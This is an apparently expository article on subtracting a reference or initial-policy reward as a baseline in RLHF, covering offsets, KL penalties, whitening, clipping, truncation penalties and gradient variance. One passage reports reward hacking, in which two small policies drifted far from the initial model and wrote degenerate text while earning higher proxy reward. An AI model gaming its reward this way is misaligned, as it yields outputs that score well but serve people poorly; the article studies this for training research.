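# Subtracting the initial policy's reward as a baseline in RLHF: effects on training stability and final quality

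## What is subtracted, and where it enters RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on human judgements of its answers. People compare answers to the same question, a second model learns to predict their choices and gives each answer a numerical score, and a reinforcement learning (RL) algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Many implementations subtract a baseline from the score before the RL algorithm uses it, so that the result measures how much an answer improves on that baseline. The baseline is either the score that the language model's own answers received before RL began or the score of some reference text.

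Subtracting the initial policy's reward looks like a formality, and whether it makes training more stable or the final model better is disputed. The dispute is hard to follow without knowing exactly which number a given recipe subtracts, because several different operations are called "baseline" or "normalisation". The KL penalty, a separate part of RLHF, also compares the model with an earlier version of itself.

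### From demonstrations to a reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the RLHF pipeline that later papers often use as their template. OpenAI used it to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

Training begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. RL starts from the resulting SFT model, which is therefore called the *initial policy*, written π₀ below. In RL, a "policy" is whatever chooses the actions. Here it is a language model that assigns a probability π(y | x) to each response y to a prompt x.

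The next step was to train the reward model. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, for some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. The team took the SFT model, removed the final layer that turns its internal state into token probabilities, and trained the rest to output a single number for a prompt and a response. This number, the reward r(x, y), is only a proxy for quality. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on data from four fifths of their labellers, the models predicted the remaining labellers' choices 69.6% of the time.

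In the last stage, the policy generates responses to about 31,000 new prompts without human labels, the reward model scores each response, and an RL algorithm updates the policy. A reference reward enters between the scoring and the update. The motivation for using one comes from how the reward model learned its scale.

### Why the zero point of a reward is arbitrary

The usual link between rewards and preferences is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ as

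P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Equal rewards give 50%. A gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training picks the rewards that make the labellers' actual choices most probable, which means minimising, over all pairs of a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the loss

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

Now add some number C(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x. The number may differ from prompt to prompt in any way at all. The gap inside the loss becomes

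[r(x, y⁺) + C(x)] − [r(x, y⁻) + C(x)] = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻),

so the loss stays exactly where it was. More preference data would not help, because labellers only ever compare responses to the same prompt and C(x) cancels in every such comparison. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proved the same for full rankings of several responses, where a factor of e raised to C(x) cancels from the top and bottom of each fraction. They call two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt.

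C(x) is the *prompt offset*. A trained reward model has an offset for each prompt, but the preference data do not determine it. If one response scores 7 and a response to a different prompt scores −3, we cannot infer from the scores which response is better or which prompt is easier. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the subject, concludes that one must either impose a normalisation or use the reward model only for the comparisons and rankings it implies.

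The offset caused a practical problem in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), which studied ensembles of reward models. In an ensemble, several reward models score the same response, and the policy trains on, for example, the lowest score. If each model has its own C(x), the lowest score may simply come from the model with the lowest offset. The study added a small term to the loss that penalises the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair. This constrains the offset by pulling the two rewards towards being symmetric around zero. The plain loss has no such constraint, so a reward model trained with it may have small or large offsets, and checking its scores is the only way to tell.

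### What the RL stage optimises

The RL stage looks for a policy π that makes the following quantity as large as possible, averaged over prompts:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), with responses y drawn from π.

The first part is the expected reward, and the second is the *KL penalty*. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that the initial policy would rarely produce. The coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for including it. The reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

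No one can differentiate through the act of sampling a word, so practitioners climb this objective with a *policy gradient*. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, breaks the update into two factors. One is the direction in parameter space that makes the sampled response more likely, written ∇ log π(y | x). The other is a number for how good the response was. A positive number raises the response's probability and a negative number lowers it. For the objective above, Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, derive the number as the reward minus β times the log ratio. With a baseline b(x) included, the gradient is

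E[ ( r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) − b(x) ) · ∇ log π(y | x) ].

A *baseline* is any quantity that is subtracted from the reward and does not depend on the response being scored. Subtracting it leaves the expected gradient unchanged and can make individual gradient estimates less noisy. Lambert's simplest example is the average reward of the current batch.

The whole bracket estimates the *advantage*, which is how much better this response did than expected. The best-known way to estimate the expected reward is with a *critic*, a second network that reads the prompt and the response so far and predicts the remaining reward. The critic is trained alongside the policy, by regression on the rewards the responses go on to receive. Ouyang and colleagues initialized theirs from the reward model. RLOO and GRPO have no critic. They sample several responses to each prompt from the current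 policy and use the average score as a *group baseline*.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm Ouyang and colleagues used, combines a policy gradient and a critic with a limit on how much each update changes the policy. Lambert's *Lecture 4* describes its training loop roughly as follows.

1. The current policy writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each response.
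3. The frozen initial policy computes how probable it would have found the same text, which gives the KL penalty.
4. The program subtracts the penalty from the reward, token by token, and uses the critic to turn the result into advantages.
5. The policy and the critic each take several gradient steps on the batch.

In step 5, PPO limits how far one lucky score can move the policy. It tracks the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability when the batch was sampled. Once that ratio has moved past a set margin, typically 10–20%, in the direction the advantage favours, the token stops contributing to the gradient. PPO uses a lot of memory because the policy, critic, initial policy and reward model all have to be loaded. Lambert estimates that for a model of 7 billion parameters, the weights alone take about 56 gigabytes.

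The reference reward is subtracted at the end of step 2, before the critic is used. The rest of the loop runs on the *centred reward*, the response's reward minus the reference reward, and the critic learns to predict that instead of the raw score. So a PPO run with a reference reward has two baselines, one fixed before training and one learned during it. If the critic already predicted each prompt's typical score perfectly, the fixed baseline would have little left to remove.

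### Three subtractions with one name

**One constant for the whole dataset.** Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the reward model's loss, so Ouyang and colleagues added a single bias before RL to make the labellers' demonstrations score 0 on average. This shifts every reward by the same amount, so a prompt whose scores were ten points higher than another's still has scores ten points higher.

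**The mean score of initial-policy samples, prompt by prompt.** Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, sample k responses to each training prompt from the SFT model before RL begins, score them with the reward model, and store the results. During RL the reward becomes

r(x, y) − (1/k) · [r(x, y₁) + … + r(x, yₖ)], with y₁ … yₖ drawn from π₀.

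Subtracting the initial policy's average reward on a prompt exactly cancels any offset shared by all responses to that prompt. With few samples, the average is a rough estimate of the initial policy's typical reward, but the error is the same for every response to the prompt. Because the average comes from stored scores, it stays fixed as the policy improves. Late in training, most responses may score above it, whereas a group baseline rises with the policy.

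**The score of one reference text, prompt by prompt.** Here the reward becomes r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref), where y_ref is a chosen response to the same prompt. The offset cancels again. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, point out what is left: under the Bradley–Terry model, σ of this difference is the probability that a person would prefer the response to the reference text. Training for harmlessness, they took variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference. No stock phrase could serve for helpfulness, so they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the SFT model and built an estimate of the 85th percentile of their scores. That choice is a hybrid. It draws on the initial policy's samples, as Shen and colleagues do, but sets the bar at a good response and not an average one. (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues then bend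 the centred reward through a further function, which is a separate intervention with effects of its own.)

Papers do not always distinguish between these baselines. Rafailov and colleagues write that earlier work normalised rewards to have an expectation of zero "for all x", which suggests a correction for each prompt, but later in the same paper they describe earlier work as using a human-completion baseline. Ouyang and colleagues also use human completions, but they compute a single correction for all prompts. Anyone comparing results across papers has to check which baseline each team implemented, because only the per-prompt versions address the offset.

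The KL penalty is separate from the reference reward, though the two are easy to confuse because the "reference model" in the penalty is usually the same initial policy whose samples supply the reference reward. The penalty compares the probabilities of one response under the current policy and under the initial policy, without using the reward model. Its size depends on the response, so it is not a baseline, and it changes which policy is best. On the first update the two policies are identical, so every log ratio is zero and so is the penalty, while the reference reward applies in full from the first step. Shen and colleagues therefore use both, keeping the KL term in their objective alongside the centred reward.

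### A worked example

In an invented example, a reward model happens to give prompt A an offset of 10 and prompt B an offset of 0. The policy writes a better and a worse response to each prompt. For both prompts, the better response scores 2 points higher, so the reward model predicts that about 88% of people would prefer it.

Suppose also that four samples from the initial policy score 9, 10, 10 and 11 on A and −1, 0, 0 and 1 on B, for means of 10 and 0. The human-written demonstration for A is excellent and scores 12, while the one for B is ordinary and scores 0. Subtracting their average, 6, from every reward would give the demonstrations a mean of zero.

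| Reward the RL algorithm receives | A, better | A, worse | B, better | B, worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 11 | 9 | 1 | −1 |
| Minus one constant for the dataset (6) | 5 | 3 | −5 | −7 |
| Minus the initial-policy mean (10 for A, 0 for B) | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Minus the reference text's score (12 for A, 0 for B) | −1 | −3 | 1 | −1 |

The gap between the better and worse response is 2 in every row for both prompts. The rows differ in the sign and size of the weight that a policy gradient with no critic would put on each response. With raw scores, the gradient pushes up both responses to A, the worse one almost as hard as the better one, and barely affects the responses to B. Subtracting the constant leaves the ten-point difference between the prompts unchanged, and the gradient now pushes down the better response to B. A batch-average baseline would do much the same, since a batch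 mixes prompts.

Subtracting the initial policy's mean reward makes the two prompts look identical, and the preference data can't show any difference between them. A baseline estimated from one sample instead of four would be noisier. If the one sample for A had been the response that scored 11, the two entries for A would be 0 and −2.

Subtracting the reference text's reward removes the offset just as completely, but the results for A and B still differ. The remaining difference comes from the texts themselves, because A's human writer did better than the initial policy usually does and B's did not. Both responses on A therefore count as failures in the policy gradient, even though one is better than the initial policy's average.

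The KL penalty affects all four rows equally. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of A's better response from −42 to −40, and β is 0.05, within the 0.01 to 0.1 range Lambert gives for common setups. The penalty is then 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, and the entries in that response's column fall to 10.9, 4.9, 0.9 and −1.1. If A's worse response has become less likely, its log ratio is negative and the same formula adds a little to its reward. Both adjustments are unrelated to the ten-point gap between A and B.

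## What published training recipes subtract and the reasons they give

OpenAI's early RLHF papers all set the reward's zero point before training the policy. They differ in which texts score zero, and they give only brief reasons for this step.

### OpenAI's recipes from 2019 to 2022

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue stories in a chosen style and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. They shifted and rescaled the reward model so that its scores on the initial policy's responses had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. According to Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a close study of the code OpenAI released, the frozen pretrained model responds to a sample of prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and the program measures the scores' mean μ and standard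 deviation σ. It then divides every later score by σ and subtracts μ/σ. If the mean were 3 and the standard deviation 2, a response that used to score 6 would score 1.5, or one and a half standard deviations above the initial policy's average.

The stated purpose was to keep the reward model's scale consistent across training. The scale could easily have changed in this project because, in some runs, Ziegler and colleagues collected new human labels during RL and retrained the reward model 19 times, each time from a random final layer. Preference data do not determine the reward model's offset, so each new model could have had a different one, which would have shifted all the policy's rewards at once. Tying the scale to a frozen model's responses prevents this shift on average. It does not remove prompt offsets, because μ is a single average over all prompts.

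Later measurements suggest how large such a jump could be. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained each of their reward models with four random seeds. At 2.8 billion parameters, the average score on validation data had a standard deviation of about 2.4 across seeds, compared with about 1.4 for the scores that one such model gave to different responses.

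*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) keeps the shift but changes the reference, and it describes no rescaling. After training the reward model on comparisons of Reddit summaries, the team normalised it so that the human-written summaries in the dataset scored 0 on average. They give no reason alongside the description. Ziegler's reason also applied less by then, because the team now gathered labels in large batches between rounds of training and the reward no longer changed during an RL run.

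The choice of reference sets the policy's average reward at the start of training. Under Ziegler's normalisation, this is 0 by construction. Under Stiennon's, it is below 0 if the reward model rates the initial policy's summaries below the human ones. Labellers preferred the summaries of even a supervised model ten times the size of the smallest RL-trained policy to the human ones only 43% of the time, which suggests that the reward model would too.

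Ouyang and colleagues used Stiennon's step for InstructGPT. Their stated reason was that adding a constant to every reward leaves the reward model's loss unchanged. This explains why the step doesn't harm the reward model, but not how it helps RL.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, also set the initial policy's average reward to 0, but for measurement rather than training. They trained policies against "proxy" reward models of various sizes, then scored the results with a larger "gold" reward model that stood in for human judges. Each reward model had its own zero, so they recentred the scores after the experiments to make the curves comparable. A curve's height then shows the gain over the initial policy.

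Gao and colleagues say that this adjustment cannot affect best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. They also expect it to make little difference to RL, because the Adam optimiser is insensitive to the scale of the loss. That argument applies to rescaling the reward but not to shifting it, because a shift can turn a positive policy-gradient weight negative, and Adam does not reverse that change.

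Researchers still measure improvement against the initial policy's reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) studies how much gold reward a policy gains over its base policy, given a limit on KL divergence and a fixed number of human comparisons. The gain alone doesn't show the starting reward, which can matter. In Gao's experiments, larger policies performed better overall but gained less from RL than smaller ones.

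### Whitening and the KL penalty

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, gives more explicit reasons. Meta used separate reward models for safety and helpfulness, each with an output between 0 and 1. It used the safety score for prompts tagged as risky and for any response whose safety score fell below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. It then reversed the sigmoid to return the score to an unbounded scale, and "whitened" the result. Meta found whitening important for increasing stability and for balancing the reward properly against the KL penalty.

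Whitening usually means subtracting the mean of a set of numbers and dividing by their standard deviation. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the balance between the reward and the KL penalty, but dividing by σ does, because a policy that maximises r/σ − β · KL also maximises r − σβ · KL. If the scores had a standard deviation of 2, then β = 0.01, Meta's setting for its two smaller models, would act like 0.02 on the original scale. Meta's second reason therefore supports the division, while the first could apply to either step.

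Llama 2's switch between reward models also depends on the zero point. The safety threshold of 0.15 corresponds to −1.73 on the unbounded scale. If a response to an untagged prompt scores −2.5 on that scale, or about 0.08 after the sigmoid, its reward comes from the safety model. If the safety model scored every response to that prompt 2 points higher, the same response would score −0.5, or about 0.38, and its reward would come from the helpfulness model instead. Whitening is applied after the switch, so it can't correct which model is used.

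A recipe that lists "reward whitening" may not centre the rewards. Hugging Face found that OpenAI's 2019 code adds the mean back after the division when it whitens rewards, and leaves it out only when it whitens advantages. The code also whitens per-token rewards after adding the KL penalty to them, so the division does not change the balance between reward and penalty.

*Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) distinguishes what it calls reward normalisation from reward whitening. Reward normalisation uses a mean and a standard deviation that are estimated from the initial policy before PPO and kept constant during training, while reward whitening rescales each batch by that batch's own spread. The distinction matters because the paper's method uses the trained critic to guide text generation. A critic trained on normalised rewards predicts normalised rewards, so its predictions cannot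 be put on the same scale as the reward model's scores without the two constants. When the constants are unavailable, the method uses the critic's own estimate instead.

Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses "normalisation" for yet another operation: squeezing all rewards into the range from 0 to 1.

### A separate reference for each prompt

None of the shifts so far removes prompt offsets. An open-source reproduction of Stiennon's work does, but it presents the step as Stiennon's own. *Learning to Summarize using trlx*, a Weights & Biases write-up of an example for the training framework trlX, gives the formula f(x) = rm(x) − rm(x_ref), where rm is the reward model. Directly below the formula, it repeats Stiennon's sentence about giving the reference summaries a mean score of 0. The formula subtracts the score of an individual reference, but the sentence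 describes one constant for the whole dataset.

Huang and colleagues reproduced the same summarisation work with the Pythia family of models. They followed Stiennon's version, scoring every human summary in the SFT dataset and building the average into the reward model as a bias. They also published several summaries of a single Reddit post with scores from a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model, which illustrate the difference. The first column below gives four of those scores, rounded, and the other two are calculated by subtraction.

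| Source of the summary | Score | Minus the human summary's score | Minus the SFT model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy after PPO | 2.87 | 4.53 | 6.29 |
| Human writer | −1.66 | 0 | 1.76 |
| SFT model | −3.42 | −1.76 | 0 |
| Pretrained model | −6.72 | −5.06 | −3.31 |

The trlX formula sets this human summary's score to 0, whereas a bias computed over the dataset does not. The other scores can then be read as preferences relative to the human summary. For example, a score of −1.76 means that, according to the reward model, the SFT summary has about a 15% chance of beating the human one. The last column is noisy because it uses only one SFT response.

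*Helping or Herding?* applies the correction earlier, during reward model training, with an auxiliary loss that penalises the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair. If a prompt has one pair of responses that score 11 and 9, their sum is 20 and the penalty is proportional to 400. Subtracting 10 from both scores brings the penalty to zero and keeps the gap of 2. In general, subtracting the average score of the responses in a prompt's pairs minimises the penalty for that prompt. Ouyang and colleagues drew most of their comparison data from SFT policies. On similar data, the loss would bring the initial policy's average reward close to zero for each prompt, without extra sampling before RL.

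The loss has two limitations as a substitute for subtraction. First, when a prompt has several responses, the penalty can reach zero for every pair only if all the scores are zero, so it also slightly shrinks the gaps between scores, and its weight has to stay small. Second, it trains the offset only on prompts in the preference data. On new prompts, the scores stay centred on zero only as well as the reward model generalises, and *Helping or Herding?* found that reward models with similar performance on familiar data can give very different rewards once a policy trains against them.

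### The penalty for unfinished responses

Most of RLHF depends only on differences between rewards, but a few settings compare a reward with a fixed number. The most common is the penalty for a response that does not end properly.

Reward models learn to score complete texts. In Huang and colleagues' pipeline, the training loss uses the reward model's output only at the token that marks the end of the text, so the output at other tokens is meaningless. In one summary that they print token by token, the output is below −3 for most of the text and reaches 0.65 at the end. A response that reaches the length limit before it ends has no valid score, so the program has to assign one.

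Ziegler and colleagues gave a score of −1 to story continuations with no full stop between tokens 16 and 24, and to summaries with no line break between tokens 55 and 75. Huang and colleagues gave −1 to any summary that lacked the end-of-sequence (EOS) marker. They call this the "EOS trick" and suspect that Stiennon's team did the same. The rule gives these summaries a defined score and also discourages long answers, since the policy has only 53 tokens in which to finish.

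A reward of −1 punishes an unfinished response only if finished responses score higher. On Ziegler's scale, −1 was one standard deviation below the initial policy's average, so if the scores were normally distributed, about 16% of that policy's finished responses would score lower. Huang and colleagues kept the −1 without the rescaling, on a scale whose zero is the average score of human summaries. For the Reddit post in the table, the human summary and the SFT summary both score below −1, so a policy could score higher by not finishing than by writing the SFT summary. The pretrained model's summary of that post breaks off mid-sentence, and replacing its score of −6.72 with −1 would raise its reward by more than five points. A high offset makes the penalty too large. If the initial policy averages 10 on a prompt, −1 is a penalty of 11 points, which is large enough to dominate a batch.

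Subtracting the initial policy's reward fixes this only if the program subtracts before it applies the penalty. The SFT summary in the table then gets 0 and an unfinished one gets −1, as intended. If the program inserts the −1 first, the unfinished summary ends up with −1 + 3.42 = 2.42, which is still higher than the SFT summary's 0.

Training can still succeed when the reward's zero point is badly placed. Huang and colleagues report that their trained models always learned to end their summaries, which they attribute to using separate tokens for the end of a text and for padding. If one token serves both purposes, supervised training ignores it, and the model never learns to stop.

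### Clipping

The other setting that depends on zero is *reward clipping*, which replaces rewards outside a fixed range with the nearest bound. In the earlier example, the raw rewards were 11 and 9 for prompt A and 1 and −1 for prompt B. Clipping these to the range from −5 to 5 gives both responses to A a reward of 5, so the policy can no longer learn which is better. Subtracting the dataset constant of 6 first keeps A's rewards different but moves B's to −5 and −7, which clipping then makes equal. Subtracting the initial policy's mean for each prompt first puts all four rewards between −1 and 1, so clipping does not change them. Subtracting a baseline after clipping cannot restore the lost differences.

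If the mean and standard deviation come from the initial policy and stay fixed, clipping limits how much extra reward a response can get for improving on that policy. With a bound of 2, any response at least two standard deviations above the initial average gets the maximum reward, and many responses may reach it late in training. This slows learning, but that may be desirable where very high proxy rewards are untrustworthy.

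*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), a study of which PPO settings keep training stable, tried normalising and clipping rewards. It found the best clipping bound hard to determine in a limited number of trials because the reward model's scores and human evaluation disagreed, and it recommends a loose bound combined with other constraints on the policy. Clipping the advantages severely had much the same effect as clipping the rewards. Training followed similar trajectories with and without reward scaling, which divides rewards by a measure of their spread. This is direct evidence against at least one kind of rescaling, published the same month Meta called whitening important for stability.

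### Libraries and textbooks since 2024

Since then, general-purpose tools have mostly treated reward normalisation as one option among many. *OpenRLHF* (2024), which describes an open-source training framework, includes it among a dozen or so tricks for PPO and gives "training stability" as the purpose. The framework also normalises advantages, using statistics from all the machines in a training run. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), which proposes an alternative to PPO, notes that PPO in TRL, Hugging Face's training library, whitens advantages and that the library describes this as important. Lambert's textbook lists reward normalisation, reward whitening and advantage whitening as choices for the implementer, and remarks that popular tools differ widely in such details. It gives firmer advice on truncated answers, recommending that implementers score only responses that end and penalise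 the model for running too long.

Group baselines, as in RLOO and GRPO, take away most of the reason for a separate reference reward. If a program subtracts a reference c from every score for a prompt and then subtracts the group's average r̄, the result for response i is

(rᵢ − c) − (r̄ − c) = rᵢ − r̄,

and c has vanished. This makes the step redundant in those algorithms, though it tells us nothing about how many laboratories have dropped it. Nor does it cover the fixed settings. A −1 for an unfinished response enters the group's average next to the other scores, and on a prompt where finished responses score −3 it would be the best result in the group.

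### Tests of single steps

Published recipes describe what a team did but rarely report results without a given step. Huang and colleagues did this for reward whitening, training models of several sizes with and without it. The policies trained with whitening wrote shorter summaries, which GPT-3.5 preferred less often when used as the judge. The lower win rate may be largely due to length. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that length accounted for about a third of their RL-trained policy's advantage over the supervised model at 6.7 billion parameters. Because this form of whitening adds the mean back, the comparison tests rescaling and has little bearing on subtraction.

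The same project shows that one successful run is weak evidence for any single ingredient. All its policies were trained with the reward centred so that the dataset's human summaries had a mean of 0. GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human ones nearly 80% of the time. But centring did not prevent reward hacking in two runs at 1 billion parameters, which drifted to KL divergences of around 50 and 85 and began to write sentences with no spaces between the words. These two runs received higher rewards than the other runs, even after the KL penalty, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time.

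Differences in software can also be mistaken for an effect of the reward. When Hugging Face rebuilt OpenAI's 2019 code, it found that PyTorch and TensorFlow implement a small constant in the Adam optimiser differently. Early in training, with the same data and settings, the PyTorch version changed the policy about six times as much as the TensorFlow version, measured by approximate KL, and PPO's limit on policy changes took effect 4.4 times as often. If a team switched libraries and added a reference reward at the same time, it could not tell which change had altered its training curves.

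## What the subtraction leaves unchanged and how it alters gradient noise

Teams that centre the reward mostly say they do it for stability. We can work out part of what plain subtraction can do with algebra, using a very small example. A prompt has only two possible responses, a better one that scores 11 and a worse one that scores 10. The policy has one adjustable parameter, the logit θ, and gives the better response with probability p = σ(θ), which starts at 0.5.

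### The expected gradient

For each sampled response y, the baseline adds −b(x) · ∇ log π(y | x) to the policy gradient. To average that term over the policy's own responses, multiply by each response's probability and add up. Leaving the minus sign aside, this gives

b(x) · Σ π(y | x) ∇ log π(y | x) = b(x) · Σ ∇π(y | x) = b(x) · ∇ Σ π(y | x) = b(x) · ∇1 = 0.

The first step holds because ∇ log π equals ∇π divided by π, and the last because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are. Raising one response's probability lowers the total probability of the others, so giving every response the same weight produces an expected gradient of zero. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, states the result for policy gradients in general. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) prove it in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language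 Models*.

In the two-response case, ∇ log π is 1 − p for the better response and −p for the worse one. The expected gradient is therefore

p · (11 − b) · (1 − p) + (1 − p) · (10 − b) · (−p) = p(1 − p),

and b has dropped out. The expected gradient is 0.25 when the responses are equally likely, and 0.09 once the better response has reached a probability of 0.9.

The proof requires that b does not depend on the response being scored. A stored average of initial-policy scores meets this condition, even if it is a poor estimate, because its samples were drawn before the current response. A plain group average does not quite meet it, because it includes the scored response. With K responses in the group, this multiplies the expected gradient by 1 − 1/K without changing its direction, so a group of four gives three quarters of the true gradient in expectation. RLOO avoids this shrinkage by leaving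 the scored response out of the average.

The proof also requires the responses to be sampled from the policy being updated. In PPO this is exactly true only for the first gradient step on each batch. Later steps correct for the mismatch with probability ratios, but PPO limits those ratios, which makes the correction inexact.

The KL penalty makes the reward depend on the policy's own parameters, but this dependence does not change the expected gradient. Differentiating the penalised reward adds a term −β · E[∇ log π(y | x)], which Korbak and colleagues point out is zero by the same identity.

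### The optimal policy

An unchanged average step leaves open where training would end if it ran to completion. Korbak and colleagues prove that the policy with the highest expected reward minus KL penalty is

π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

Z(x) is a normalising constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof rewrites the objective for one prompt as

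E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π\*).

Only the last term depends on π, and its KL divergence is smallest when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy.

Subtracting a reference reward c(x) from every score leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The exponential becomes exp(r/β) · exp(−c/β), and the second factor is the same for every response, so it cancels between the numerator of π\* and Z(x). With β = 0.5 and equal starting probabilities, the raw scores of 11 and 10 give exponentials of about 3.6 billion and 485 million. After subtracting 10.5, the exponentials are 2.72 and 0.37. The ratio is 7.39 in both cases, so the optimal policy chooses the better response 88% of the time.

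The result also holds for suboptimal policies. Subtracting c(x) lowers the objective by the same amount for every policy, so it doesn't change their ranking. This matters because a real network cannot represent every distribution and uses the same parameters for all prompts. If an update improves the policy on prompt A but makes it worse on prompt B, the subtraction doesn't change the net effect on the objective. The argument fails for a nonlinear function of the centred reward, because the exponential no longer splits into a factor that depends on the original reward and one that depends only on the prompt.

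If two runs differ only by a plain subtraction and one ends with a better model, the difference cannot come from the objective and must come from how training moves towards the optimum with finite samples, a learned critic, clipped updates and a limited number of steps.

### Gradient noise

Training never sees the expected gradient, only an average over the responses it happened to sample. Write n(y) for the squared length of ∇ log π(y | x), which measures how strongly a response would move the parameters if its weight were 1. The variance of one response's contribution, summed over all parameters, is

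Var(b) = E[(r − b)² · n] − ‖expected gradient‖².

The baseline cannot affect the last term. The first term is a quadratic in b, and setting its derivative to zero gives the least noisy baseline,

b\* = E[r · n] / E[n].

This is an average of the rewards in which responses with large gradients count for more. Korbak and colleagues derive it in the same way. Completing the square shows the price of any other choice:

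Var(b) = Var(b\*) + E[n] · (b − b\*)².

The extra noise grows with the square of the baseline's distance from b\*, whether the baseline is above or below it. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) uses this fact to construct pairs of baselines with identical variance. The same fact implies that a baseline reduces noise, compared with having none, only if it is closer to b\* than zero is.

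The formula quantifies the weakness of a single constant for the whole dataset. In the earlier example, if the two responses to each prompt are equally likely, b\* is 10 for prompt A and 0 for prompt B. Without a baseline, the squared distances from b\* are 100 and 0, an average of 50. Subtracting the constant 6 makes them 16 and 36, an average of 26. No single constant can bring the average below 25, but subtracting the initial policy's mean reward for each prompt brings it to zero.

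### The two-response prompt before and after training

When the two responses are equally likely and there is no baseline, the better one contributes 11 × 0.5 = 5.5 to the gradient and the worse one contributes 10 × (−0.5) = −5. The average is the true gradient, 0.25, but each single-sample estimate misses it by 5.25, or 21 times the gradient itself. The variance is 5.25², or about 27.56. With the initial policy's mean reward of 10.5 as the baseline, the contributions are 0.5 × 0.5 and (−0.5) × (−0.5). Both equal 0.25, so the variance is zero.

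If training then raises the better response's probability to 0.9, the policy's mean reward rises to 10.9 and the stored baseline of 10.5 is out of date.

| Baseline | Variance at p = 0.5 | Variance at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.56 | 9.18 |
| Initial policy's mean, 10.5 throughout | 0 | 0.0144 |
| Current policy's mean, 10.5 and then 10.9 | 0 | 0.0576 |
| Least noisy baseline b\*, 10.5 and then 10.1 | 0 | 0 |

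Subtracting either mean removes more than 99% of the noise, but the outdated mean leaves only a quarter as much as the current one. This difference comes from the weights n(y). At p = 0.9, the squared gradient is 0.1² = 0.01 for the better response and 0.9² = 0.81 for the worse one, or 81 times as large. The worse response is sampled one ninth as often, so it has nine times the total weight, which lowers b\* to 10.1.

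For any p, the current mean is 10 + p and b\* is 11 − p, so they move in opposite directions as the policy improves. The stored baseline of 10.5 always lies halfway between them. For this prompt, it therefore produces a quarter of the gradient noise that the current mean does throughout training after the start.

### When the current mean is the least noisy baseline

Papers often present the current policy's mean reward as the variance-minimising choice. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) does so, and Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *V0.5*, likewise call the true expected reward the optimal baseline. The exact relation, which Chung and colleagues derive, is

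b\* = mean reward + Cov(r, n) / E[n].

The covariance is positive if higher-scoring responses tend to have larger squared gradient norms, and negative if they tend to have smaller ones. The usual claim therefore holds when the reward and the squared gradient norm are uncorrelated. When they are correlated, an outdated baseline gives noisier gradients than the current mean only if it is farther from b\*.

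Korbak and colleagues credit Peter Dayan with first observing this in 1990, for a choice between two options. Weaver and Tao (2001), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that the best constant baseline equals the long-term average reward, but only as their method approaches its setting with no bias and high variance. The two-response prompt shows that this equality does not hold for a single scored response.

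A language model's confidence creates a correlation between reward and gradient size. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, approximate a token's squared gradient from the output probabilities alone, as 1 minus twice the sampled token's probability, plus the sum of all tokens' squared probabilities. This is close to zero when the model was almost certain to produce the token. As training makes high-scoring responses more likely, their gradients shrink, the covariance turns negative and b\* falls below the current mean reward. Chung and colleagues describe this as the typical course of optimisation. Once the policy has improved, the initial policy's mean reward is also below the current mean, so it may be closer to b\* than the current mean is.

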